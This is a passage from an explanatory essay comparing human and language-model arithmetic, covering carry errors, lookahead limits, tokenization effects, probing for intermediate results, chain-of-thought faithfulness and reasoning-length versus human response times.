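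In the brain scans, activity around the intraparietal sulcus increased with the sum of the units, while the need to carry was associated with activity in left-hemisphere language areas and the basal ganglia. Klein and colleagues link this second pattern to following a procedure. The evidence that carrying adds a separate processing demand is tentative, because they used a lenient statistical threshold.

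Participants also took about 240 ms longer to choose when the wrong answer was off by ten than when it was off by two. Forgetting to carry in a two-digit sum produces an answer that is off by ten, so people may be slower to notice this mistake than a small miscount.

### Mental strategies and subtraction bugs

People can add numbers in their heads without working from right to left. For 147 + 255, they can add the hundreds to get 300, the tens to get 90 and the units to get 12, then combine these to get 402. They can also change the problem, for example to 150 + 255 − 3. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking studies, reports that people of all ages mix such transformations with counting and recalling answers from memory, on both easy and difficult problems.

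Someone who works from left to right still has to deal with the carry. After adding the hundreds and tens they have 390, and adding the units brings the total to 402. English speakers also say the "four hundred" first, so they face the same conflict as the model, but they finish the calculation before they speak. A model that answers directly can't go back and change a 3 it has already written.

People who use the column method may have learned it wrongly. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued that many of children's subtraction mistakes come from faithfully following a procedure that contains faults, which they called "bugs". In one common bug, the child takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. To solve 85 − 29, the child takes 5 from 9 to get 4 and 2 from 8 to get 6, and writes 64 instead of 56.

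A single answer of 64 could be a slip, but a child with this bug will also answer 45 to 52 − 17 and get 58 − 27 right. If a whole page of answers fits this pattern, the errors reveal the child's algorithm. Brown and Kurt VanLehn later proposed that bugs arise when children reach a step they can't carry out and improvise. For instance, a child who doesn't know how to borrow from a zero may leave the zero unchanged and continue, getting 206 instead of 196 for 305 − 109.

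### How far ahead a model looks

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models have a systematic weakness of their own. In their account, a model that is about to write a digit looks at the column to the right but no further. If the two digits there add up to t, the model picks at random between two values for the carry,

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋.

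The carry out of the tens column can depend on whether that column receives a carry from the units, but only when the tens digits add up to 9. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry is 1 either way, and the model correctly starts its answer with 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry is 1 if the units carry and 0 if they don't. The units do carry, so the answer should start with 4, but the model starts with 3 half the time.

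To test this, Baeumel and colleagues gave five kinds of sums, 100 of each, to Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write one digit at a time. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units, which stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
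| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry passes through | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |

Both models did poorly on exactly the sums where the rule does not determine the answer. They got 256 + 142 wrong far more often than 252 + 163, whereas a person should find the first sum easier because it needs no carry.

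The rule does not describe the models perfectly, though. If they picked at random, they would get about half of the sums in the last two rows right, but they got 71% to 86% right, so they must have some information about the units column. Probes found little of this information. Just before the models wrote the first digit, a probe could read the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

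With random digits, a column sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so the rule should get the first digit right in 95% of ordinary two-number sums. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4% because they count the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Their figure is close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%, but the match is partly a coincidence, and the five kinds of sum are better evidence.

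Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, made almost no mistakes on these short sums. Baeumel and colleagues also gave it six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds to reach the first token, 223. The model's accuracy on the last digit of that token fell sharply, but it did well when the carry came directly from the hundreds. The limit therefore seems to apply to digits rather than tokens.

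The rule also predicts more errors when more numbers are added, because the carry can then be larger than 1 and more column sums leave it uncertain. When adding four three-digit numbers with no solved example in the prompt, Mistral answered 42% correctly, Gemma 38% and Llama 60%. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

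The transformer architecture allows a longer lookahead. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition circuits directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, which normally become less accurate as numbers get longer. With the circuits, the models solved every test sum of up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that five to eight consecutive columns that each add up to 9 can make the circuits fail. Any given five columns all add up to 9 in only one random sum in 100,000, so a model can do very well on random tests and still have a limited lookahead.

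### Looking for the carry inside the model

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) looked for carries in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B Instruct by training probes on each of its 32 layers, at the last position before the answer. The form of the problem, such as whether the two numbers were equal, became readable first. For four-digit numbers, this probe was almost perfect by layer 14. The carries and the sum came next, and both were almost perfectly readable by layer 19. The separate digits of the sum became reliably readable only after about layer 28. With early decoding, which converts the activity of intermediate layers into output predictions, the correct answer first ranked top somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

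Yan compares this sequence to the way people break a calculation into steps. But a person using the column method finds the digits one at a time and puts them together to get the sum. In Llama, the digits seemed to become readable after the sum, and the carries for all three columns appeared within a few layers. The probes for the units, tens and hundreds peaked in that order, but only about a layer apart, which is weak evidence that the model works from right to left.

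Even the order in which the sum and its digits appear is uncertain, because the probes differed in task and training data. The probe for the sum only had to distinguish ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which it could do from the last digit alone. It was also trained on 4,000 problems, while the probes for separate digits were trained on 1,000. As Yan acknowledges, none of these probes shows that the model uses the information they detect.

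Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Probes could read the carries there too. Dalton then swapped activity between sums that differed in whether a given column received a carry. For example, 4,325 + 1,248 = 5,573, so if the swap removed only the carry from the units, the model should answer 5,563. Patching the activity just before that step never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs of problems. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap produced it in 12.5% of pairs.

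Despite these failures, the model could still have an internal carry, either spread across positions that Dalton didn't patch or stored in a form that the swap didn't capture. But so far there is much better evidence that models represent carries than that they use them.

Carries that a model writes down are easier to test. Dalton let Olmo write out its working, then blocked later tokens from attending to particular steps. In the final version of the model, after reinforcement learning, blocking a step about a carry changed later predictions more than blocking a random step. The model therefore depends to some extent on its written carries, as a child does on the small 1 above a column. However, a change in its predictions doesn't always make the answer wrong.

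### Errors in very long sums

Larger models make similar mistakes when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without tools. They asked for only the answers to sums of two random numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually used a short program to compute the sum.

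All of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show how well newer models can add without tools.

Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had moved sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, the correct answer is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

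In a close carry error, the model carries when the column to the right adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, counting any carry that column receives. Starting the answer to 147 + 255 with a 3 is an error of the second type, because the middle column adds up to 10 (4 + 5 + 1).

| Model | Errors of either kind | More common kind | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry | Up to 3 |
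| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment | 1 |

Close carry errors resemble the smaller models' lookahead failures, but the two categories only partly overlap. One-digit lookahead cannot determine the carry when a column's two digits add up to 9 before any incoming carry. Close carries also include columns such as 6 + 4 with no incoming carry, where one-digit lookahead would get the carry right. With random digits, only about half of close carries are cases it cannot determine.

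A poor estimate of the sum's size could also cause these errors, as it could in Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-digit sums. Bie and colleagues analysed only the answers, which can't show whether Claude Opus 4.1 relies on such an estimate. Some of the models they tested can reason before they reply, so the errors may arise during that reasoning rather than in a single forward pass.

### Independent errors

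Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors occur largely independently of one another. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p. If a sum contains n of them, and the model makes no other mistakes, the probability of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02 and n = 10, this is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Roughly a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a sum with ten of them has about 50 digits. At 100 digits, the same model would succeed about 67% of the time, so a weakness that hardly shows in short sums can cause errors in many long ones.

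The formula also predicts where the first error will be. The probability of getting the first i close carries right and the next one wrong is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The researchers chose p for each model to fit its overall error rate, then checked the predictions on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, which is consistent with their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits.

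Unlike a child's bugs, these errors are independent of one another. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger fails every time the top digit is the smaller one. If p is 0.02, the model gets the same kind of column right 98% of the time, so its errors look more like slips by someone who knows the method. The errors may still not be random. A model might fail every time on a few combinations of digits, and its errors would still look independent if those combinations were scattered across the sums.

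### What tokenization explains

Misalignment depends partly on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5, like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, splits long numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, so the fourth token of a ten-digit number has only one digit. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one.

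The earlier experiments in *Tokenization counts* show how such grouping can cause errors. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the model reads the first number as 830, 208 and 0, and the second as 352, 945 and 6. It has to write the answer as 118, 315 and 36. The 830 and 352 count ten-thousands, but the 118 counts hundred-thousands, so the groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question.

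Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, groups the digits from the right. This raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% in the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4. Other separators, such as #, worked almost as well in GPT-3.5, so the improvement came mainly from the grouping rather than the familiar look of the commas.

Without separators, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either number being added. In almost all of its errors, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The position of the error was as regular as it is when a child has a bug in their procedure. But the whole answer can be predicted from a child's bug, whereas the model's wrong digit followed no clear rule.

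The number of carries had no clear effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy. In *The Role of Number Notation*, people found sums harder as the number of carries increased, although that experiment used an unfamiliar base-4 notation.

Grouping doesn't explain all misalignment, because the models that read single digits made more of these errors overall, even though their tokens always line up. Keeping track of columns seems to be difficult in itself. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy often dropped sharply on sums longer than those in their training data. Labelling each digit with its column helped one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, with longer sums, although the labels contain no information about carries.

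### Learning the easy parts first

Models might still resemble people in how they learn to carry. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer transformer on five-digit sums. They sorted the training problems into those that only required adding two digits, those that also used a carry, and those in which a column received a carry and passed one on. The model's errors fell fastest on the first kind, somewhat more slowly on the second, and much less steadily on the third. The model also learned the units digit of the answer well before the others.

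Some attention heads specialised in adding digits and others in using carries. The model solved 89.1% of sums with one head and 99.9% with three. Each head attended to only three neighbouring digits, which is not enough when a carry passes through many columns.

Qiu and colleagues also tested what they call human strategies, but on multiplication and division instead of addition. Writing the answer from right to left raised a three-head model's accuracy from 89.8% to 99.8% when it multiplied a long number by a single digit. With two long numbers, the basic model got nothing right, and reversing the answer didn't help. Writing out the intermediate products raised accuracy to 80.2%, and doing both raised it to 99.6%. In long division, which people do from left to right, reversing the answer made a deeper model worse.

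Qiu and colleagues conclude that models and people may share cognitive processes, but the structure of the task is a simpler explanation. The units column never receives a carry, so it requires less information than any other column. A column that uses a carry requires the same information as one that doesn't, plus the carry. Most learners that improve gradually would master these three cases in the same order, regardless of their internal mechanisms. Long chains of carries are also rare in random sums, so the model is trained on few of them.

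The task itself can also explain why humans and models share strategies. Starting from the right removes the need to look ahead, because each carry is already known when the solver reaches the next column. Marr's cash register starts from the right for the same reason, even though it doesn't have human cognition.

A similarity that the task doesn't require would be better evidence. For example, 24 + 37 and 17 + 39 both need one carry and have similar answers, but people find 17 + 39 harder because 7 + 9 is larger than 4 + 7. If 17 + 39 were also harder for a model, the need to carry could not explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and they collected no data from people.

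### The same wrong answer

A person and a language model can both answer 302 instead of 402 for 147 + 255, but they make different errors. The person adds the middle column, gets 10, and forgets to carry the 1. The model writes the 3 before it has determined whether the middle column produces a carry, then gets the other two digits right.

A larger set of sums could tell people and models apart. A person who tends to forget carries should also answer 315 to 252 + 163, where the middle digits make 11, and should have no trouble with 256 + 142, which has no carries. Mistral and Gemma got the first sum right and had trouble with the second. People also slow down steadily as the digits get larger, while the larger models' carry errors were concentrated in columns that add up to 9 or 10. A column like 9 + 8 is among the hardest for a person, but it is one of the clearest cases for a model that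 only has to determine whether to carry, because 17 is well above 10.

People can misalign numbers too, for example by writing 567 under the first three digits of 1,234 instead of the last three. That mistake is easiest to make when the numbers have different lengths, but the models in *AI-rithmetic* misaligned numbers of equal length. The jumps of three places and GPT-3.5's trouble with the fourth digit have no obvious human counterpart, because they follow token boundaries, which people never see.

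## Where intermediate results are kept

A person or model solving 47 + 38 − 29 from left to right has to keep the 85 somewhere until subtracting the 29. A person can hold it in working memory, a model can hold it in the residual stream, and either can write it down. Either may also reach 56 without computing 85.

### Human working memory

Someone who hears the problem has to remember the 29 while adding 47 and 38, and then the 85 while subtracting. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Graham Hitch, adults listened to multi-digit additions, worked them out in their heads and wrote down the answers. They made more mistakes on digits they had to remember for longer before writing them, for instance when Hitch asked them to write the hundreds first. He concluded that people gradually forget both the original numbers and their partial results unless they use them soon. A person can therefore do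 every step correctly and still get the wrong answer, for example by remembering 85 as 83 and then subtracting 29 to get 54.

Retrieving the answer to a single sum such as 7 + 8 from memory produces no partial results, so it should need less working memory than counting or breaking the sum up. Ineke Imbo and André Vandierendonck tested this in 2007 by telling adults which strategy to use on simple sums while they did a second task. A second task that required constant decisions interfered with all the strategies, but least with retrieval. One that only occupied people's inner speech interfered with counting and breaking the sum up, but not with retrieval.

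Cragg and colleagues found that children and adults need working memory for every strategy, including retrieval. They used a control condition to separate the effect of memory load from that of distraction. Retrieval may need working memory because a person still has to hold back competing answers, as in Campbell's network model, so remembering and calculating differ in degree.

### How many steps fit into one pass

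A model is less likely to lose the 29, because the token stays in the text and attention heads can look it up in any layer. The model is limited more by how many steps it can do in a row. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so if the model needs the 85 before it can subtract, the layers that subtract must come after the layers that add. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so if one addition took ten of them, the model could fit at most three dependent additions into a forward pass.

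A model also can't send a late result back to an early layer. If it finishes computing 85 in layer 25 at one position, attention heads at later positions can read that result only from layer 26 onwards. But if the model writes "85" as a token, the number enters the next pass at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers for the subtraction.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this limit in 2023 by proving that a circuit of fixed depth can simulate a single pass of a transformer with limited numerical precision. Most theorists believe such circuits can't solve certain problems that seem to require long sequences of steps. But adding up a list of numbers isn't one of these problems, because a shallow circuit can do it in parallel.

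The helix described earlier shows how a model might do this for 47 + 38 − 29. On the period-10 circle, the three numbers are at 252°, 288° and 324°. Adding the first two angles and subtracting the third gives

252° + 288° − 324° = 216°,

which is the position of 6. On the period-100 circle, the same calculation is

169.2° + 136.8° − 104.4° = 201.6°,

which is the position of 56. A model that combined all three angles at once would get the right answer without representing 85 at any point. Nobody has shown that a model solves three-number problems this way, but the example shows why a correct answer is not evidence of a hidden 85.

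### Three numbers at the last position

If a model does compute 85, it could do so as soon as it reads the 38, and store the result at that position. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B needs to do this on problems such as 42 + 20 − 15.

They restricted the model in three stages. In the first 15 layers, they replaced the activity at each position with its average over many problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The position of the 38 therefore carried information about 38 and the type of problem, but nothing about the 47. The last position could attend to all the others in the next two layers, but only to itself and a marker at the start of the text in the remaining 15.

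The restricted model still solved 94.4% of the a + b − c problems that the intact model got right. No information passed between the positions of the three numbers, so the model cannot have computed 85 at the position of the 38. If it computed 85 at all, it did so at the last position.

This shows that the model doesn't need to compute 85 earlier, but the intact model may still do so. Mamidanna and colleagues also stopped the last position in the intact model from attending to the others in a single layer. Doing this in the first of the two transfer layers sharply reduced accuracy on every type of problem, so the intact model depends on this late transfer too.

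The model also seems to transfer each number separately. The restricted model still got 95.0% of a + b − c problems right after the researchers removed 56 of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers. On a + b + c problems, three of the heads that mattered each attended to a different number.

Mamidanna and colleagues used early decoding to look for the final answer, which became readable around layer 24, but they did not report looking for the intermediate result, 85. Their experiments therefore do not show whether the model computes 85 in the few layers after the numbers arrive and before the answer becomes readable.

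### Looking for the 85

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results at the last position, the equals sign, in Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model. They took the residual stream at that position after a given layer and transplanted it into the same model as it processed "0 + (0 − 0) =". If the model then answered 85, for example, the transplanted activity must have contained 85 in a form the model could output. They repeated this for each layer and for many kinds of expression, with 2,000 problems of each kind.

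The findings depended on the expression. For (a + b) + c, the intermediate result became readable in the late layers and then faded as the final result replaced it, as one would expect if the model used the intermediate result to compute the final one. For (a − b) − c, the intermediate and final results became readable together. For (a + b) − c, the form of 47 + 38 − 29, the intermediate result hardly became more readable in any layer.

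Li and colleagues found the same three patterns with early decoding and with problems reworded as questions, equations or short stories. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar trend. A model could still hold 85 in a form that neither method detects. But both methods found a + b when the next step was to add c, so it would be odd for the model to store the same sum in an undetectable form when the next step was to subtract.

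Li and colleagues chose a longer expression, (a − b) + (c − d), to test whether the model uses intermediate results. They could typically read the two differences after layer 33 and the final result after layer 36. They then disabled the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either layer 33 or layer 36. The table shows how often they could read each value.

| Heads disabled | a − b | c − d | Final result |
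|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Most important for layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Most important for layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Li and colleagues conclude that layer 36 relies on the differences from layer 33, but their evidence is suggestive but indirect. The disabled heads bring in the original numbers, so disabling them could damage the final result even if the model never used the differences. A more direct test would replace only the value of a − b and check whether the answer changed by the same amount. The final result was also readable far more often than either difference (first row), which counts against their account.

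A smaller study, *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025), tested Llama 3.2 3B on expressions such as 2 + 3 * 3, in which the multiplication must be done first. The model solved 4,401 of 8,547 problems. In 63.6% of the solved problems, early decoding found the intermediate result, such as the 9 from 3 * 3, between layers 16 and 27. This result always became the top prediction after an MLP rather than after attention, which fits the earlier evidence that MLPs do the arithmetic.

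The researchers didn't change the 9 to see whether the answer changed with it. They switched off the attention output of one layer at a time, which made intermediate results appear less often but also caused many wrong answers. Without attention in the first layer, for instance, the model got 95.7% of the problems wrong, so it's unclear whether the errors came from losing intermediate results or from general damage to the model.

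Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also examined how the model determines which operation comes first. They swapped parts of the activity at the plus sign with the corresponding parts at the multiplication sign. In several cases, this made the model's top prediction the answer you get by ignoring the rule that multiplication comes first, such as 35 instead of 23 for 3 + 4 * 5. The swapped parts therefore influence the order of operations, although the researchers had selected them because they favoured the wrong answer. A probe also identified with perfect accuracy whether an operator came first or second in the calculation. However, in the examples they give, (2 + 3) * 4 and (2 * 3) + 4, the operator on the left always applies first, so a probe could succeed by detecting its position.

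Models therefore produce some intermediate results within a single pass, but the best search did not find one in the case most similar to 47 + 38 − 29.

### Chaining numbers directly

A model could solve 47 + 38 − 29 without the intermediate result, 85, by treating the problem as a list of signed numbers (+47, +38, −29). Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that models do something like this, and that it explains a particular kind of failure.

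Suppose a problem gives a = 47 + 38 and b = a − 29, and the task is to find b. A model can skip computing a and add the numbers with the signs they have in the equations, which gives 47 + 38 − 29 = 56. If the second step is instead b = 99 − a, the correct answer is 99 − 85 = 14, but the same method gives 47 + 38 + 99 = 184. The minus sign now applies to all of a, so the solver must either work out that a is 85 or reverse the signs of both 47 and 38.

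Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems with up to five additions and subtractions. They used modular arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 22, so that each number was a single token. The model had to give its answer without writing any steps.

When the training problems always listed the steps in order, the model learned to calculate them one by one. It solved all the test problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never trained on problems that long. Lin and colleagues found the intermediate results by patching, which means copying activations from the model's run on an altered problem into its run on the original. For example, a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5 make d equal to 15. Changing the steps to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10 leaves d at 15, while changing them to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4 makes it 9. Once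 the model had computed d, activations from the first altered problem no longer had an effect, while those from the second still did, as expected if the model passes on only the value of d.

Lin and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step was six tokens long. When a token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the model failed completely, but accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could attend to the end of the previous step. Together with the patching results, this is strong causal evidence that a transformer can compute and use hidden intermediate results.

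The researchers then trained the same kind of model on problems with the steps in random order. This model did well only when it didn't have to subtract a variable. The table shows its accuracy on test problems with the steps in order.

| Length of problem | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
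| 5 steps | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. If the model had been working step by step, 3 − a should have been about as easy as a − 3, as it was for the model trained on ordered steps.

Lin and colleagues also tested four large models from 2024, instructing them to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. Accuracy also fell sharply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The order of the steps made less difference.

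These tests didn't cover the large models' internal workings, and 99 − a might be harder for them for some other reason, such as appearing less often in training. But GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. If it had been computing every intermediate result in sequence, the nine-step problems should have been much harder to fit into one pass. Newer models may do better, but these results make chaining the most likely explanation for the models tested.

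Chaining would also explain why Li and colleagues could hardly find a + b in problems of the form (a + b) − c. But it wouldn't explain why b + c was equally hard to find in a − (b + c), where simple chaining would fail. Qwen may compute a − b − c instead, or it may hold b + c in a form that their method missed.

People can also avoid computing 85. Someone who notices that 38 − 29 is 9 can add 9 to 47 and get 56. This uses the same property of addition as the model's shortcut, but the person still has to remember an intermediate result, though 9 is easier than 85.

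### Whether written steps carry the calculation

A model that writes "47 + 38 = 85" before its answer may be working out the problem as it writes, or it may have already found the answer and be writing a plausible explanation. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Given three examples, models solved these by writing out the equations, then B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

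The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer. They kept any calculation in the training problems out of the test problems, so a probe could not rely on having memorized that 2 + 3 goes with 5. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe identified B 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. The figure for A was nearly identical in most of the nine models, which suggests that the probes were mostly guessing the most common digit. Once the model was writing its steps, probes identified both values almost perfectly, often a few tokens before the value appeared.

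An earlier version of this study, the April 2025 revision of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), instead reported that models solve one-step parts of a problem before they begin to write.

| Best probe accuracy before writing (Qwen2.5-7B) | B, which takes one step | A, which takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 version | 99.7% | 54.7% |
| 2026 version | 50.5% | 17.9% |

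The rule against repeated calculations is new in the 2026 version and is the most likely reason for the change. There are only 200 ways to add or subtract two digits, and fewer when every result must be a single digit. A probe with 10,000 training examples could therefore learn the answer to each combination from the activity for 2 and 3, even if the model hadn't added them. The newer figure for B is still well above chance, so the model may do part of the calculation early.

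In both versions, the model followed its written steps. In the earlier experiment, Kudo and colleagues copied activity from a problem with B = 2 + 3 into one with B = 2 + 4, but forced the written solution to continue with 2 + 4. The model's answer matched the text in all 2,000 cases.

For the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues patched one equation at a time, over four layers at once, to trace each written value to its source. Changing the activity at the written equation B = 2 + 3 changed the 5 that Qwen wrote next, while doing so at the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect. When Qwen then wrote A = 1 + 5, the 5 depended on the written B = 5 and no longer on B = 2 + 3, so Qwen was copying the stored result rather than repeating the addition. The final answer depended mainly on the last few steps.

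The original problem mattered so little partly because the models copied out each equation before solving it, which gave them a more recent version to use. In some other model families, the original equation had a weak effect on the written 5. Kudo and colleagues also point out that in easier tasks, such as judging statements about sport, another researcher predicted a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, so the model may not need its written steps in those cases.

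Qwen solved 77.8% of these arithmetic problems when it had to write only A = 6, and 99.5% when it could first write B = 5. So it could often find the answer without the extra step, but when it had room to write, it left the final calculation until later. This fits the finding by Mamidanna and colleagues that calculation happens at the last position, just before the model produces a number.

The written steps are better evidence than the explanation Claude gave after adding 36 and 59, because the model uses the steps to reach its answer. But they show only the result of each step. The text "B = 5" doesn't show how the model added 2 and 3, which it still did within a forward pass.

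### Why writing helps

Writing down the 85 helps a person mainly by freeing working memory. They no longer have to rehearse the number while they subtract, and they can look back if they forget it. A model already has the whole problem in its context, so the written number is less useful to it as a memory aid. Writing the number gives the model another pass through its layers to continue the calculation, and a standard token for 85 in place of whatever internal form the number had.

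Writing out intermediate steps might also help people and models for the same reasons. *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* tests two possible reasons, using analogies instead of arithmetic. The first is that training data often contain the individual steps of a problem but rarely the whole sequence. The second is that doing one step at a time reduces interference between similar pieces of information.

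The first explanation applies easily to arithmetic. Solving all 729,000 two-digit problems of the form a + b − c step by step requires only 8,100 different additions and, since the sums run from 20 to 198, another 16,110 subtractions. A solver who knows these 24,210 steps can solve every problem, even though it has seen hardly any of them in full. This is true of both people and models, whether they remember the steps or compute them.

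Earlier research had found that both people and models have more trouble with analogies between distant concepts. In the analogy study, experiments with language models and with transformers trained on artificial data showed that the structure of the training data could explain this. When people and language models did a new word analogy task, similar meanings could interfere with one another and worsen performance. This interference also led people to work through the problem step by step.

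Similar interference could occur in arithmetic. In people, 8 × 6 can trigger recall of the answer to 8 × 7. In Llama 3 8B, information about 47, 38 and 29 reaches the last position within two layers, so the model has to keep the three numbers distinct while it combines them. Writing 85 first would let it work with two numbers at a time. But the analogy study didn't test arithmetic, and it is not known how much of the benefit of writing comes from less interference and how much from the additional layers.

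### Turning written steps into direct answers

A model can also learn to do without steps that it used to write. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber took a model that wrote out its working and kept training it while gradually deleting the written steps, beginning with the first, until the model gave only the answer. A small GPT-2 model trained this way could multiply two nine-digit numbers almost without error, whereas training it on answers alone failed for numbers with more than four digits.

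Children also drop visible steps with practice, first counting on their fingers and later just saying the answer. But according to retrieval theories, including instance theory, children stop counting because they have stored the answers to particular sums. The model can't have done this, because there are about 800 quadrillion pairs of nine-digit numbers and it could train on only a tiny fraction of them. It must have learned a method that works for new problems.

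In that respect, the model is more like an adult who, as Barrouillet and Thevenot propose, still counts but too fast to notice. The mental abacus is an even closer human parallel. People who have practised with a real abacus for years can solve new problems by imagining the beads.

However, the model may not be carrying out the deleted steps internally. Lin and colleagues' two GPT-2 models both gave direct answers, but one had learned to compute each intermediate result and the other to chain the numbers. Correct answers to ordinary problems would not have distinguished them. To find out whether a model still carries out the deleted steps, researchers would have to look for each deleted result inside it and check whether changing that result changes the answer.

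Any steps a model carries out internally have to fit into its layers. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some of them down, because it can't take longer over a single pass. A person using an imaginary abacus can spend more time on a longer problem, and is limited mainly by how many beads they can keep in mind.

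## Whether problems that take people longer also take models longer

A reasoning model can write more before it answers a harder problem, so the length of its chain of thought is its closest equivalent to a response time. If people and models solve problems in similar ways, we might expect models to write more on the problems that take people longer.

### The cost-of-thinking study

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model. They compared the time people took with the number of tokens in the model's chain of thought. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem requires.

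The study covered seven tasks. Two were arithmetic, one with problems written in digits and the other in words. The others were syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are consistent, problems about relations between things, intuitive judgements about short stories, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from example pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

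*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), a later study of the same question, found that within a task, the problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer chains of thought in models. The correlation averaged 0.57. Across tasks, the correlation between average response time and average token count was 0.97.

The second figure rests on only seven points, one for each task, so it is less impressive than it looks. ARC puzzles took both people and models the most effort and arithmetic the least, and extreme points like these can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. People also answered the ARC puzzles by editing a grid, so their times include editing as well as thinking. Hu and Wang left ARC out when they tested two other models, and found a correlation of about 0.89 across the remaining six tasks.

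The correlation within tasks is better evidence about mechanisms because it compares problems of the same kind. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise in the human data. The arithmetic data, for example, consist of 1,680 answers to 168 problems, or ten per problem, so one slow participant can noticeably change a problem's average.

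Accuracy is little help in comparing people and models on these sums, because people solved 96.0% of the problems in digits and 95.1% of those in words, and reasoning models made almost no mistakes. Arithmetic was the easiest task for both, but this does not show that they solve it in similar ways, since sums are also easier than the puzzles for a pocket calculator. Comparing easier sums with harder ones is more useful, and that comparison became part of the dispute over the study.

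### A bird, a car and a pocket of effort

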